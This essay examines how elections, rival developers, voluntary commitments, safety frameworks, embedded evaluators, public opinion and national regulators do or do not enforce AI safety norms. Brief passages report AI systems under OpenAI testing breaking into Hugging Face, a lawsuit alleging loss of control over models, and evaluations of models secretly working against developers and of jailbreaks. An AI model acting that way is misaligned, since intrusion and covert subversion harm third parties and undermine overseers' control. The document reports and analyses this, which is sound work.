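Elections give a scattered public its best chance to punish someone, because voting takes little effort and every vote counts the same. Organised interests can still influence which candidates voters hear about. In the United States they often do this through super PACs, political funds that may spend unlimited amounts on an election if they do not coordinate with a candidate.

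Leading the Future, a super PAC that wants rapid AI development and light regulation, raised $125 million in the second half of 2025, according to *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026). OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and his wife gave $25 million, and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave $12.5 million each. Olson would expect this of people with a great deal at stake.

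His theory explains the other side less well. Public First, which campaigns for stricter rules, also raised its money from a few wealthy sources. Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026) reports that Public First's nonprofit arm received $20 million from Anthropic. The donors may sincerely want safer AI, but Anthropic would also be subject to any new rules and may prefer some to others. Much of the organised argument about regulating the industry has therefore been between parts of the industry.

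The two networks met head-on in a Democratic primary in New York in June. Alex Bores, who had written the state's AI safety law, was running for Congress. Leading the Future spent $8 million against him and Public First spent $15 million for him, and he lost. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* gives totals for the whole campaign, shortly after the elections on 3 November:

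| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Position on federal AI rules | Lighter | Stricter |
| Spending | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Candidates elected to Congress | 41 of 48 | 10 of 17 |

The last row makes Leading the Future look more successful than it was. Many of the candidates it supported were in safe seats and would have won without its help, and many had hardly any record on AI. Its riskier bets went badly. It and a linked fund spent $4.1 million to $4.8 million (reports differ) supporting Darline Graham, a Republican senator in South Carolina, who lost in a state that Trump had won by 18 points. In *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*, White (2026) counted AI and cryptocurrency funds together and found that they had backed the loser in nine of the first twelve competitive races to be decided.

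Public hostility changed how the donors behaved. Sledge (2026) found in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that the two largest AI networks spent $50.7 million on primaries but put only 5% of their direct spending into contested races in the general election. They cut back once they saw how voters felt about AI. Brockman also backed out of giving another $25 million in September, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*. Leading the Future explains the pattern differently, saying that money has more effect in primaries, where voters know less about the candidates.

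Whether voters were enforcing a safety norm is less clear. In exit polls, 56% called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their decision, but the question didn't separate the two. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) attributes much of the effect to anger about data centres, the buildings full of computers on which AI models run. People who live near one can hear the noise and may blame it for their electricity bills. They have a lot at stake, know who is responsible and can easily find one another, so they are closer to Shasta County's ranchers than to Dewey's scattered public. A developer could satisfy many of them by building somewhere else, without testing its models any more carefully.

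Even so, the elections gave supporters of AI safety rules more power. Democrats won control of Congress, and its new members include Scott Wiener and Manny Rutinel, who wrote AI laws in California and Colorado. Supporters would need two thirds of both houses to pass a federal law that Trump opposes.

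## Do AI developers hold one another to safety norms?

AI developers watch one another constantly, and more closely than voters can from the outside. The few companies that develop frontier models study one another's releases, hire from the same pool of researchers, and in several cases belong to the same industry association, the Frontier Model Forum. Because they are the closest thing in AI to a small community, informal control is more likely to work among them than among customers or voters.

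Rivals also have the skill to judge one another's work. PYMNTS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Evaluate Safety of Each Other's AI Models* describes how Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's models in August 2025 and published the results. Anthropic found that OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini behaved as well as its own models or better, but that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 sometimes behaved in worrying ways, especially when someone tried to misuse them. OpenAI found that Claude was good at recognising which instructions should take priority, but did less well against jailbreaks, which are attempts to talk a model out of its safeguards. But the exercise was voluntary and covered only models that were already public. It could not have revealed whether either company had skipped a safety test before a release.

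Developers also have fewer ways to punish a breach than diamond dealers do. A dealer whom the others shun has trouble getting stones, but a company that trains its own models can mostly carry on without its rivals' help. Its rivals can still damage its reputation. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) cites research suggesting that AI companies often respond to public evaluation, particularly when it affects hiring or their relations with regulators.

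### Eight promises to the White House

In July 2023, seven companies made eight voluntary commitments to President Biden's White House. Eight more companies joined in September, and Apple followed in July 2024. They promised, among other things, to attack their own models to find dangers (red-teaming), to share information about risks, and to reward outsiders who report flaws. They also promised to guard their model weights, the trained parameters that a thief would need to copy a model. The White House did not set up a way to check whether they did any of this.

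In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) tried to check from the outside whether 16 companies had kept their commitments. They split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and looked for evidence in what the companies had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers scored every indicator separately and agreed 76% of the time, and the whole team settled the disagreements. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, followed by Anthropic at 80%, and Apple scored lowest, at 13%. The average score was 52% in the published abstract and 53% in the paper's results.

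A company that published no evidence scored 0, even if it had kept its promise in private. Only one of the eight commitments was a promise to report to the public, and a company may have good reason not to publish evidence on some of the others. This matters most for model weight security, where 11 companies scored 0 and the average was only 17%. (The paper's results section gives 23%, because Palantir has full marks in the table but none in the text.) Describing defences in detail may help a thief, but Wang and colleagues point out that at least one company had published evidence for each of the security indicators, so the others could probably say more than they do.

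The results for individual indicators are more informative than the average. All 16 companies reported what their models can do, which also helps promote them. Nine showed that they shared information with other companies beyond what they published, but only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared such information with the government. All 16 had promised to help citizens understand the technology, but none showed that it had done so.

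Some promises were too vague for anyone to say what would break them. Wang and colleagues gave credit for constructive steps even when a company's other conduct contradicted them. Meta earned the point for protecting children because it works with child protection groups, although the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. A rival that wanted to accuse Meta of a breach would first have had to establish what the promise meant.

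### Did the promises weaken as more companies joined?

The companies that signed in July 2023 scored 69% on average, and those that signed in September scored 45%. The table breaks down this difference using Wang and colleagues' scores for each company.

| | July signatories | September signatories |
|---|---|---|
| All eight commitments | 69% | 45% |
| All except model weight security | 72% | 48% |
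| Red-teaming | 57% | 21% |
| Sharing information about risks | 75% | 38% |
| Rewards for reporting flaws | 71% | 6% |
| Research on major problems, education and public understanding | 43% | 33% |

The commitments may have suited the later signatories badly. Wang and colleagues note that all the companies made essentially the same commitments, although some mostly do not develop models and so have few weights to protect. But the gap is just as wide when weight security is excluded from the scores. A bad fit could also raise a company's score, because companies that make no audio or images received full marks for labelling such content.

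A bad fit may explain more of the difference in red-teaming. It is a less convincing explanation for the difference in rewards, since any company that sells AI can pay outsiders to find faults in it. Salesforce already had such a scheme but did not say that it covered its AI systems. Of the commitments in the table, the gap is smallest for research and education, which a company can support whether or not it trains models.

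The scores also don't show that the group became too large, because the high scorers had more in common than signing early. Inflection signed in July and scored 37%, below the average for companies that signed in September. The other six July signatories were the six companies that belonged to the Frontier Model Forum at the end of 2024. They averaged 74%, compared with 41% for the ten companies outside the forum. A small part of their lead comes from one of the 30 indicators, which was membership in a forum that shares information about risks.

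Forum members may behave better because they watch one another. Alternatively, the companies under the most public scrutiny may have both joined the Forum and documented their actions more carefully. Wang and colleagues suspect that the July signatories' business practices simply matched the promises more closely. Nobody scored the companies before July 2023, so the study cannot show whether the commitments changed their conduct.

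### The frameworks promised in Seoul

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies signed further voluntary commitments, and others joined later. Each agreed to publish a safety framework, a policy that sets out how it will find, measure and limit catastrophic risks from its models. Twelve companies did so, but Stelling and colleagues name six that had not: 01.AI, Inflection, Minimax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. None of the six belonged to the Frontier Model Forum when Wang and colleagues listed its members.

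It is easy to check whether a developer has kept a promise to publish a framework, but the framework may contain very little. Stelling and colleagues at the research organisation SaferAI scored the twelve frameworks against 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Firm wording such as "we will" scored higher than tentative wording such as "we may consider". The median score was 18%.

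| Company | Score | Company | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | Amazon | 18% |
| OpenAI | 33% | xAI | 16% |
| G42 | 24% | NVIDIA | 16% |
| Meta | 21% | Magic | 11% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | Naver | 10% |
| Microsoft | 18% | Cohere | 8% |

These scores measure documents, and a company may do more or less than it writes down. Stelling and colleagues also deliberately set a demanding standard for a young industry, and SaferAI had helped G42 write the framework that came third. Other graders reach different results. AI Lab Watch, which also counts evidence such as safety research, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%, whereas Stelling and colleagues scored the two almost equally. Unlike a diamond dealer, who could rely on one notice board, an AI company's customers have to choose among several sets of scores.

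Stelling and colleagues also calculated that a company that copied the best practice among the twelve on each criterion would score 54%, three times the median. Only Anthropic described in detail a senior executive responsible for risk, and only OpenAI and Naver gave a board committee a clear duty to oversee risk. G42 promised a yearly outside audit, and Anthropic promised a review, about once a year, of whether it had followed its own procedures.

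A company could copy most of these arrangements without solving any scientific problem. If developers held one another to the standard of the best, these practices should have spread, but they mostly had not. Some companies may have similar arrangements and not mention them. The best practices also come partly from firms outside the leading group, which may find it easy to make promises they will never have to act on, because their models are weaker.

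### Late and missing reports

A model card is a document that describes a model's abilities, limits and the tests it has been through. Anyone can see when a company releases a model without one, so the norm of publishing a card at release should be among the easiest to enforce. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published a model card about three weeks later, after critics complained.

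xAI released Grok 4 without a model card in July 2025, although it had promised in its framework to share the results of its tests. Safety researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic criticised the company publicly, and it published a model card the following month. Criticism from rivals and other outsiders seems to have worked in both cases, in that the missing document appeared. But it came too late for anyone who wanted to know about the risks before the model was on sale.

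xAI also changed its rules. It had published a draft framework in February 2025, and the final version came out in August. According to Stelling and colleagues, the draft contained specific limits on dangerous capabilities, and Grok 4 exceeded those for cyberattacks. The final version left the limits out. xAI had committed in February to having outside teams test its safeguards, and to notifying law enforcement immediately in certain cases. By August it said only that it "may" notify them, and the commitment to outside testing had gone.

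An AI company writes its own safety framework, so when critics hold it to a promise, it can weaken the promise instead of keeping it. A person who breaks a norm in Shasta County cannot do this, because the norm consists of what his neighbours expect. The company takes less risk in weakening a promise if few people compare the two versions. Google DeepMind also made its framework vaguer without explaining why. One version gave a model that could double the pace of AI research as an example of what would cross a threshold. The next version defined the threshold as a substantial acceleration "from historical rates".

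### Promises that depend on rivals

Several frameworks let a company take fewer precautions if its competitors do. The version of Anthropic's policy that Stelling and colleagues scored let the company lower its safeguards if competitors lacked equivalent ones, on the grounds that this would then add little to the overall risk. Anthropic promised that in that case it would acknowledge the danger and press the US government to act. Meta's limits apply only when its model would "uniquely" enable a threat. The latest version of Google DeepMind's framework lets the company justify releasing a model by how little risk it adds relative to competitors' models.

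The Frontier Model Forum defends this approach, arguing that fixed limits could put a careful company at a disadvantage when others go ahead with weaker safeguards. In Bicchieri's account, people prefer to follow a norm on condition that enough others do, and the companies state that condition openly in these clauses.

The drawback of conditional promises is that one company's lapse can release all the others. Suppose each of five developers has a 10% chance per year of dropping a safeguard for reasons of its own. If their promises are independent, an average of 4.5 developers will still have the safeguard after one year, and about four after two. If each keeps it only as long as all the others do, the chance that any of them still has it is 59% after one year and 35% after two. Real companies might not react so mechanically. But each company judges for itself whether its rivals have fallen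 short, and may be tempted to decide that they have.

Anthropic went further in February 2026, when it removed its promise to stop unilaterally if it could not make a model safe enough. It had been the clearest example of a developer with such a promise. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This is the reasoning of the prisoner's dilemma. Anthropic explained the change at length, which Stelling and colleagues consider a better way to revise a framework than the unexplained changes at xAI and Google DeepMind.

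Rivals had little standing to object when Anthropic gave up its promise on pausing, because few of them had made one as firm. Most frameworks describe pausing with phrases such as "may consider". A norm that only one member of a group follows is closer to a private conviction, so Anthropic could not expect other companies to join it in keeping the promise or to punish it much for dropping it.

### Outside evaluators and the White House Accord

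In July 2026, AI systems that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. After the details came out, Anthropic promised to let independent evaluators work inside the company with the same access as an employee. Sam Altman pledged on 12 September that OpenAI would do the same. For once, competition led developers to promise more outside scrutiny, because neither company wanted to look less willing to accept it.

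A joint promise followed on 29 September, when President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord* sets out the four layers of control that they agreed to:

- technical controls that monitor what a model can do and how it behaves, covering cyber, biological and chemical threats and unintended hacking;
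- an internal team that checks whether these controls work and has problems fixed;
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator who assesses the same thing;
- an independent committee of the board that oversees the process and receives the reports.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* describes the layers as things companies "should" put in place, and notes that nobody can enforce the accord in court. Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the meeting but did not sign, although both companies had been members of the Frontier Model Forum.

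Trump called the accord "morally binding" and compared it to a constitution. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, called it a starting point for standards across the industry. The accord improves on the 2023 commitments in one respect, because it provides for someone outside the company to check whether the controls work. It also leaves open the possibility that the four layers could become law.

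The accord's weakness is how much it leaves the companies to decide. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that it does not appoint a common auditor or specify a testing method. The auditors report to a committee of the company's own board, so outsiders may never learn what they found. Experts quoted in Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* were concerned about the evaluators' independence, because Anthropic and OpenAI choose who reviews them. The diamond club's arbitrators were also insiders, but dealers did not choose the arbitrators for their own cases.

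The two companies then had to agree terms with the evaluators. Reuters reports that both had sought considerable control over what reviewers could publish because they feared for their trade secrets, but that Anthropic became more flexible during the talks. In October, Anthropic announced an arrangement with METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do. OpenAI followed in November with a pilot involving METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire.

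| | Anthropic with METR | OpenAI with four assessors |
|---|---|---|
| Announced | 15 October | 16 November |
| Access | Six METR staff, with roughly the access of Anthropic's own risk assessors | Different for each assessor |
| What the company may withhold | Customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture | In Apollo's case, anything too difficult or risky to share, or that would expose intellectual property |
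| Publication | No veto; Anthropic may require narrow redactions, which METR may question in public | After OpenAI has removed confidential information |

Anthropic gives METR its most generous terms. The company plans three tiers of access for evaluators, and those in the lowest tier need its approval to publish. SecureBio, a nonprofit reviewing Anthropic's work on chemical and biological weapons, is in that tier for now.

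OpenAI says its assessors get "deep access". According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, this can include source code, training data and unfinished models, depending on the assessment. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* lists procedures for settling disputes and disclosing conflicts of interest. METR will examine OpenAI's largest training run of one kind, and Apollo will look at whether models could secretly work against their developers. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week stay to review the company's own tests for deception and manipulation.

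Many safety researchers said that this was not what Altman had promised. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, observes that only two of the four assessors seem to be allowed to talk to employees. None can read the internal messages in which staff discuss their work. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved approaches Apollo's assessors, they have to tell the company before they can have a substantive conversation. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) adds that METR's assessment is narrower than the one it had proposed. (The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI.)

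Tomek Korbak, one of OpenAI's sharpest critics, was among three safety employees the company had recently dismissed. He had been the technical contact for outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack. He called Altman's pledge an "awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to drop quietly. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for this kind of assessment, that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time, and that assessors can ask to speak to staff who are not on the approved list.

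Anthropic's arrangement made this criticism easier, because when one developer gives outsiders the access of an employee, another can hardly claim that it is impossible. But someone still has to compare other developers with Anthropic. Most of those who did so were researchers and former staff, who understand how employee-level access differs from a list of approved contacts, a difference few customers would notice.

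Openness can also cause problems for a company. NPR reports that a METR report on how much Anthropic uses AI to speed up its own development has raised concerns in the field, and that some people want new regulation as a result. A company that refused outside scrutiny would have avoided this. Wang and colleagues reduce this advantage of secrecy by counting silence as failure, though that may seem harsh.

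It is hard to say how much of OpenAI's programme is due to its rival. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the programme because he thinks nobody was forcing the company to do it, though he agrees it falls short of Altman's pledge. He points out that OpenAI linked the programme to the White House Accord and did not mention the pledge. ITPro sees political pressure behind the programme. California sued OpenAI in the same week, alleging 80 incidents that showed a loss of control over its models.

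## How much do the people affected by a model disagree about it?

Most critics of OpenAI's assessment programme were specialists with similar ideas about what an outside evaluator should see. A model's users and bystanders have less in common. They may disagree about what it should say on a contested subject. For example, one grieving user might want a chatbot to draw on their faith, while another might find that intrusive. Users and bystanders may also disagree about how far to go to prevent severe harm, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon. People who disagree about religious comfort may still be able to enforce a norm against helping people make weapons, so it matters which disagreement a survey has measured.

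### What people want a chatbot to say

The 2018 Moral Machine experiment asked millions of website visitors whom a driverless car should spare in a crash. People nearly everywhere preferred to save more lives, but the preference for saving the young over the old was weaker in a group of mostly Asian countries. In 2023, researchers at Anthropic built GlobalOpinionQA, a set of questions from international opinion surveys, and found that a language model's answers tended to be closest to opinion in the United States and some European and South American countries. Neither project asked people what they wanted a chatbot to say to them.

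In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), Zhang, Milli and colleagues, most of whom work at Meta, surveyed 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 everyday requests, such as for travel advice or help with writing, and chose the best of four answers. The researchers had prepared three of the answers to differ in values: two leaned in opposite directions and the third fell between them. The fourth was an ordinary answer from Meta's model Llama.

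Most of the requests measured people's values on one of two scales that social scientists derived from the World Values Survey. One runs from traditional and religious values to secular and rational ones, and the other from economic and physical security to self-expression. In all five countries, people's average scores clustered around the balanced answers, but many people leaned clearly towards each combination of values. Much of the disagreement is therefore between people in the same country.

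The team then gave the same requests to 21 leading models. In English, nearly all of them leaned towards secular values and self-expression. Only 41% of people's scores fell within the range the models covered.

That figure probably exaggerates how dissatisfied people are with their chatbots. The researchers chose requests and answers to bring out differences in values, and their main analysis leaves out every case where someone preferred the ordinary Llama answer. Someone who likes balanced answers may also not mind one slightly more secular than their own views.

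A developer's written rules may suit people better than these results imply. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) compared the views of about 1,000 people in 19 countries with the company's Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. Participants ranked four possible answers to each of up to 20 prompts. An AI model then ranked the same answers according to the Spec, and its rankings agreed with people's about 80% of the time. Agreement was high on fairness, objectivity and admitting uncertainty. Disagreement was concentrated in political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

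The 80% agreement with the Spec does not show how much people agree with each other. If every choice between two answers split people 80 to 20, with the Spec always on the majority's side, two people picked at random would agree only 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²). If people were unanimous on every choice and the Spec favored the other answer on a fifth of them, any two people would always agree, but agreement with the Spec would still be 80%. The 80% figure may also be too high, because the AI model that did the ranking had already learned from data on human preferences. Everyone in the study could read English, and about a third lived in the United States.

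The same participants also rated and wrote criteria for a good answer, which show more of the disagreement. Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) published about 15,000 of these criteria for 986 prompts in *CoVal*. One prompt asked about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal. Some participants wanted only the advantages, with no moral or religious commentary. Others wanted the answer to include the Islamic context or the drawbacks for women.

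Hitzig and colleagues used the criteria to give each answer a single score, then tested the scores on 982 people, some of them new to the study. When two answers had different scores, a typical participant preferred the higher-scoring one a little over 60% of the time. The scores matched the crowd's average ranking in about 75% of comparisons. A single score can therefore represent a crowd fairly well even if it represents many of its members poorly. However, some of the mismatches were probably near ties, since the answers were all versions of the same text.

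### How pooled ratings handle a split

Developers often train a model on choices like these. They collect many people's comparisons of two answers, fit a reward (a number that stands for how good each answer is), and train the model to produce answers with a high reward. A common way to fit the rewards is the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance that a rater prefers answer A to answer B depends on the difference between their rewards:

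**P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B)))**

Here r_A and r_B are the rewards for answers A and B. Solving the formula for the reward gap, r_A − r_B, gives ln(p/(1−p)), where p is the share of raters who prefer A. If 60% prefer A, the gap is ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. A system that only maximises reward then gives answer A every time, although 40% of the raters preferred B, and it would do the same if the split were 51 to 49.

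Developers usually add a penalty, with weight β, that keeps the model close to how it behaved before this training. If the model was equally likely to give A or B at the start, the odds of A after training are e^(gap/β) to 1. The table shows how often the trained model would give answer A.

| Raters who prefer A | Reward gap | No penalty | Light penalty (β = 0.1) | Heavy penalty (β = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
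| 51% | 0.04 | 100% | 60% | 51% |
| 60% | 0.41 | 100% | 98% | 60% |
| 95% | 2.94 | 100% | Nearly 100% | 95% |

With a light penalty, the model almost always gives the answer most raters prefer, even when the majority is modest. A heavy penalty makes the model's answers match the split among raters, but it also limits how much the model can learn from their ratings.

Comparisons also don't record how much people care. Suppose 60% of raters would give option A ten points out of ten and option B none, and the other 40% would do the reverse. Everyone would give option C, a compromise, seven points. C has the highest average, 7 against 6 for A, but A earns the highest reward because 60% of raters choose it over C.

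The majority preference also depends on who the raters are. If 80% of people in one country and 30% in another prefer answer A to answer B, an equal number of raters from each country gives A a majority of 55%. If three quarters of the raters come from the second country, A's share falls to 42.5% and the model learns to give B. Zhang and colleagues note that an older dataset of 169,352 comparisons, all in English, came from just 115 people.

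Even a well-chosen group of people can only pick from the answers they are shown. When Zhang and colleagues had models write four answers to each everyday request, only 15% of the sets, on average, included an answer that expressed traditional values. This limits what a model can learn from PRISM, a 2024 dataset for which 1,500 people compared answers from 21 models. Standard training on PRISM's answers barely moved a model towards any of the four kinds of values the researchers studied, even when they labelled the answers to favour that kind.

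To fix this, the researchers asked one model to write four answers at once that "represent diverse values", and the share of sets with a traditional answer rose to 60%. After training on such sets, models beat their original versions in roughly 70% to 90% of comparisons, according to an AI judge. The team used this method to collect Community Alignment, a dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the same five countries. At least ten people rated the answers to each of 2,582 prompts, so other researchers can see where people disagree, though they still have to decide how a model should handle the disagreement.

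### Can one model suit people who disagree?

One option is to give different groups different settings. Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026), in *Positive Alignment*, want communities to be able to customise a model and many bodies to share its oversight. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025) also promises customisation, within limits meant to prevent real harm. If the two countries in the example had equal populations, a single model that always gives A would satisfy 55% of people, while separate national settings would satisfy 75%.

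The remaining quarter would still get an answer they did not want, now chosen by their own country's majority. Since people disagree so much within each country, national settings would leave many of them in this position. Individual settings would avoid this only where the answer affects nobody else. When a man asks Grok to undress a photograph of his neighbour, for example, the answer also affects the neighbour, who had no say in his settings.

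A model can also set out several views and let the user decide. Many people seem to like this. Participants in Hitzig and colleagues' study wanted arguments on both sides of whether a universal basic income would help the American economy and, on average, disliked a clear one-sided stance. But somebody has to decide which views to include, which is difficult when people disagree about how to treat conspiracy theories. This approach also cannot resolve a dispute over whether the model should help at all. If a user asks for instructions for a weapon, for example, the model has to either provide them or refuse.

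A related proposal, distributional alignment, aims to reflect the spread of people's preferences. In a simple version, a model would give each answer in proportion to the number of people who prefer it. This could be reasonable for writing poems but would be dangerous for deciding whether to refuse a request. If 60% of people wanted the model to refuse a request and it refused 60% of the time, a user who asked five times would have a 92% chance of getting an answer.

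Developers can also let the public help write the rules. *OpenAI x DFT* reports on a trial, funded by OpenAI, with 500 people chosen to represent the American population. Participants considered divisive cases, such as how a chatbot should respond to a request for advice about abortion. The organisers compiled the values that emerged as wisest into a "moral graph", and say the process helped to bridge divisions between participants.

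However, five hundred Americans cannot represent users in India, and people who took no part may not feel bound by the result. Whoever applies the rules also has to interpret them. OpenAI acknowledges that its rule about helping with requests from across the spectrum of opinion could be read in many ways, and that each reading could produce a different ranking of answers. The company also kept the final decision in its 2025 study. It weighed participants' wishes against its safety policy and product plans, and did not ask them afterwards whether they supported the changes it proposed.

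None of these methods removes the disagreement, and a model that always follows the majority could make its effects worse. Suppose opinion splits 60 to 40 on ten unrelated questions. A model that always gives the majority's answer would suit the average person on six of them, and only 0.6% of people would like every answer. Most people would be in the minority on something, so they might accept this as fair. But if the splits all follow the same line, such as religious belief, the same 40% will dislike every answer. They may then see the developer as an opponent and have less reason to help it enforce even the safety rules they agree with.

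### Do people agree about severe harm?

We can learn little about severe harm from the large studies of preferences because they were mostly about other things. Zhang and colleagues used everyday requests, and OpenAI chose prompts on which people could reasonably differ. A few results do suggest broad agreement. In one of OpenAI's prompts, a user asked how to adopt a child from Guatemala with forged documents and bribes, and the main criteria that emerged included refusing to give instructions. Of the five OpenAI models that Hitzig and colleagues scored, an internal version that complied more often with potentially harmful requests scored lowest on agreement with participants' criteria.

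There are also good reasons to expect agreement. Laukkonen and colleagues, who include staff of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, argue that people can justify avoiding harm whatever else they value. An epidemic, for example, would threaten conservatives and liberals alike. But the harms they list as targets of safety work range from biological weapons to bias, misinformation and manipulation. Nearly everyone opposes misinformation in general, yet what one person calls misinformation another may regard as a suppressed truth. People may therefore agree on the wording of such a norm but disagree about whether a particular answer breaks it.

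Surveys of the general public cover many more countries but ask broader questions. In 2026, Pew Research Center polled over 41,000 adults in 35 countries and separate samples in the United States. The table shows medians from its report *Concerns about AI are especially widespread in high-income countries* (2026), which compares 18 high-income countries with 18 middle-income countries.

| | High-income countries | Middle-income countries |
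|---|---|---|
| AI will lead to fewer jobs in the next 20 years | 55% | 36% |
| AI will widen the gap between rich and poor | 35% | 22% |
| More concerned than excited about AI in daily life | 40% | 31% |
| More excited than concerned | 14% | 13% |
| Have heard or read a lot about AI | 50% | 27% |
| Have heard nothing about it | 9% | 28% |

People in high-income countries worry more about AI than people in middle-income countries, but enthusiasm is equally rare in both. The difference on jobs partly reflects a difference in knowledge, since 34% in middle-income countries were not sure what AI would do to employment, compared with 22% in high-income ones. According to Pew Research Center's *Who has heard or read a lot about AI* (2026), only 4% of adults in Bangladesh have heard a lot about it. Many people whom AI may affect do not yet have an opinion that could help enforce shared safety norms.

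The answers also depend heavily on the question. Pew Research Center's *Social media and democracy around the world* reports that in 34 of 37 countries, people tend to expect AI to reduce jobs and increase inequality. Less than a week after Pew published this, Gallup released a survey that also covered 37 countries. *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds* (Chalfant, 2026) reports that in 34 of them, more adults expressed positive than negative feelings about AI. *AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use* (Diego-Rosell, 2026) adds that worry was high in Western countries. The two surveys need not conflict, because someone can enjoy using a chatbot and still expect AI to reduce jobs. But a government could cite either survey as evidence that world opinion supports its position.

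Neither survey's main results show how much people would give up for safety. If one in 100,000 biology questions came from someone planning an attack, a filter that blocked 99% of those questions and 1% of honest ones would turn away about 1,000 students, doctors and researchers for each attacker it stopped. Someone who tells a pollster that AI must never help to make a weapon may or may not accept that many wrongful refusals. People in a country with few doctors might also care more about a refused medical question than people who live near a clinic.

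The studies of chatbot answers have the same gap. OpenAI admits that its participants judged each behaviour in isolation, for instance judging erotica without considering children's safety. It also notes that a person looking at one political message cannot see the danger of a model producing millions of them, each aimed at a different voter. US polls have found that large majorities worry about serious harm from AI, but they did not measure what people would give up to prevent it either.

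It therefore seems reasonable to expect wide support for a narrow norm against helping with mass-casualty weapons, though there is little direct evidence for this. Support would probably shrink as the norm covered more requests and hindered more honest users.

### Whom would people trust to judge?

People who disagree about a model's answers might still accept the same arbitrator, as diamond dealers do. Leibo and colleagues argue that societies hold together through shared ways of resolving conflicts, even though their members want different things. They also suspect that trying to give everyone the same aims may lead one group to impose its values on the rest.

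No single power is an obvious choice to regulate AI. In 2025, Pew Research Center asked people in 25 countries whether they trusted various powers to regulate it effectively. Pew's *How People Around the World View AI* gives a median of 53% for the European Union, 37% for the United States and 27% for China. The next year, Pew put the same questions to 13,696 adults in 12 other countries, most of them middle-income, and the order reversed. *Do people trust China, the U.S. or the EU to regulate AI?* (2026) gives 43% for China, 35% for the United States and 34% for the European Union. These figures show that the regulator most trusted in one part of the world may have little standing in another. They don't show that anyone changed their mind, because the two surveys covered different countries.

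Trust in a regulator also seems to depend on what people think of the country behind it. Among Peruvians who view China favourably, 57% trust it to regulate AI, compared with 26% of those who view it unfavourably. A war or trade dispute could therefore damage a regulator's authority over AI, even if it did its job well.

Many people have more faith in their own government. In the 2025 survey, 89% of Indians and 74% of Indonesians trusted their country to regulate AI effectively. In half of the 12 countries surveyed in 2026, people trusted their own country more than any of the three powers. Trust was lower in Greece, at only 22%, and in the United States, where 44% trusted their country and 47% did not. Still, a government writing its own AI rules can often count on more support at home than a foreign regulator could.

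## What happens when countries enforce different rules on the same model?

Even a government that its people trust can have little power over the company that makes the model they use. Most frontier developers are in the United States or China, so all other countries have to regulate them from abroad. These countries cannot easily send inspectors to San Francisco or Hangzhou, but they control access to their own people, markets and public offices.

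### What can a state do to a foreign model?

Blocking is the quickest tool. A government can order internet providers to cut off a service, or app stores to stop offering it, without the developer's help. The block also cuts off people who used the service honestly. Anyone with a virtual private network (VPN), which makes traffic appear to come from another country, may get around the block.

A data-protection authority can order a company to stop processing personal data. A chatbot has to process whatever its users type, so such an order can amount to a ban. Many countries already had privacy laws when chatbots appeared, so their authorities could act before anyone had passed an AI law.

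Fines are less of a threat when the company has no money or staff in the country imposing them. In October 2025, Ofcom fined the message board 4chan £20,000 for ignoring its requests for information, plus £100 a day for up to 60 days. Even the maximum total of £26,000 has little effect unless 4chan decides to pay.

A state can also set conditions for selling a model, such as tests or documents, and order it off the market if the company does not meet them. Or it can refuse to buy the model and forbid its officials to use it. This procurement ban leaves everyone else free to use the model, but it can still hurt the company, as Anthropic found when the Pentagon turned against it.

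### Comply everywhere, comply locally, leave or disobey

A developer facing a strict national rule can follow it worldwide, make a separate version for that country, withdraw from the country, or stay and disobey. Ofcom, the British communications regulator, met several of these responses in its 2025 cases, which were not about AI. Two file-sharing services installed software that detects known images of child abuse, other sites blocked British visitors, and 4chan did not respond to Ofcom.

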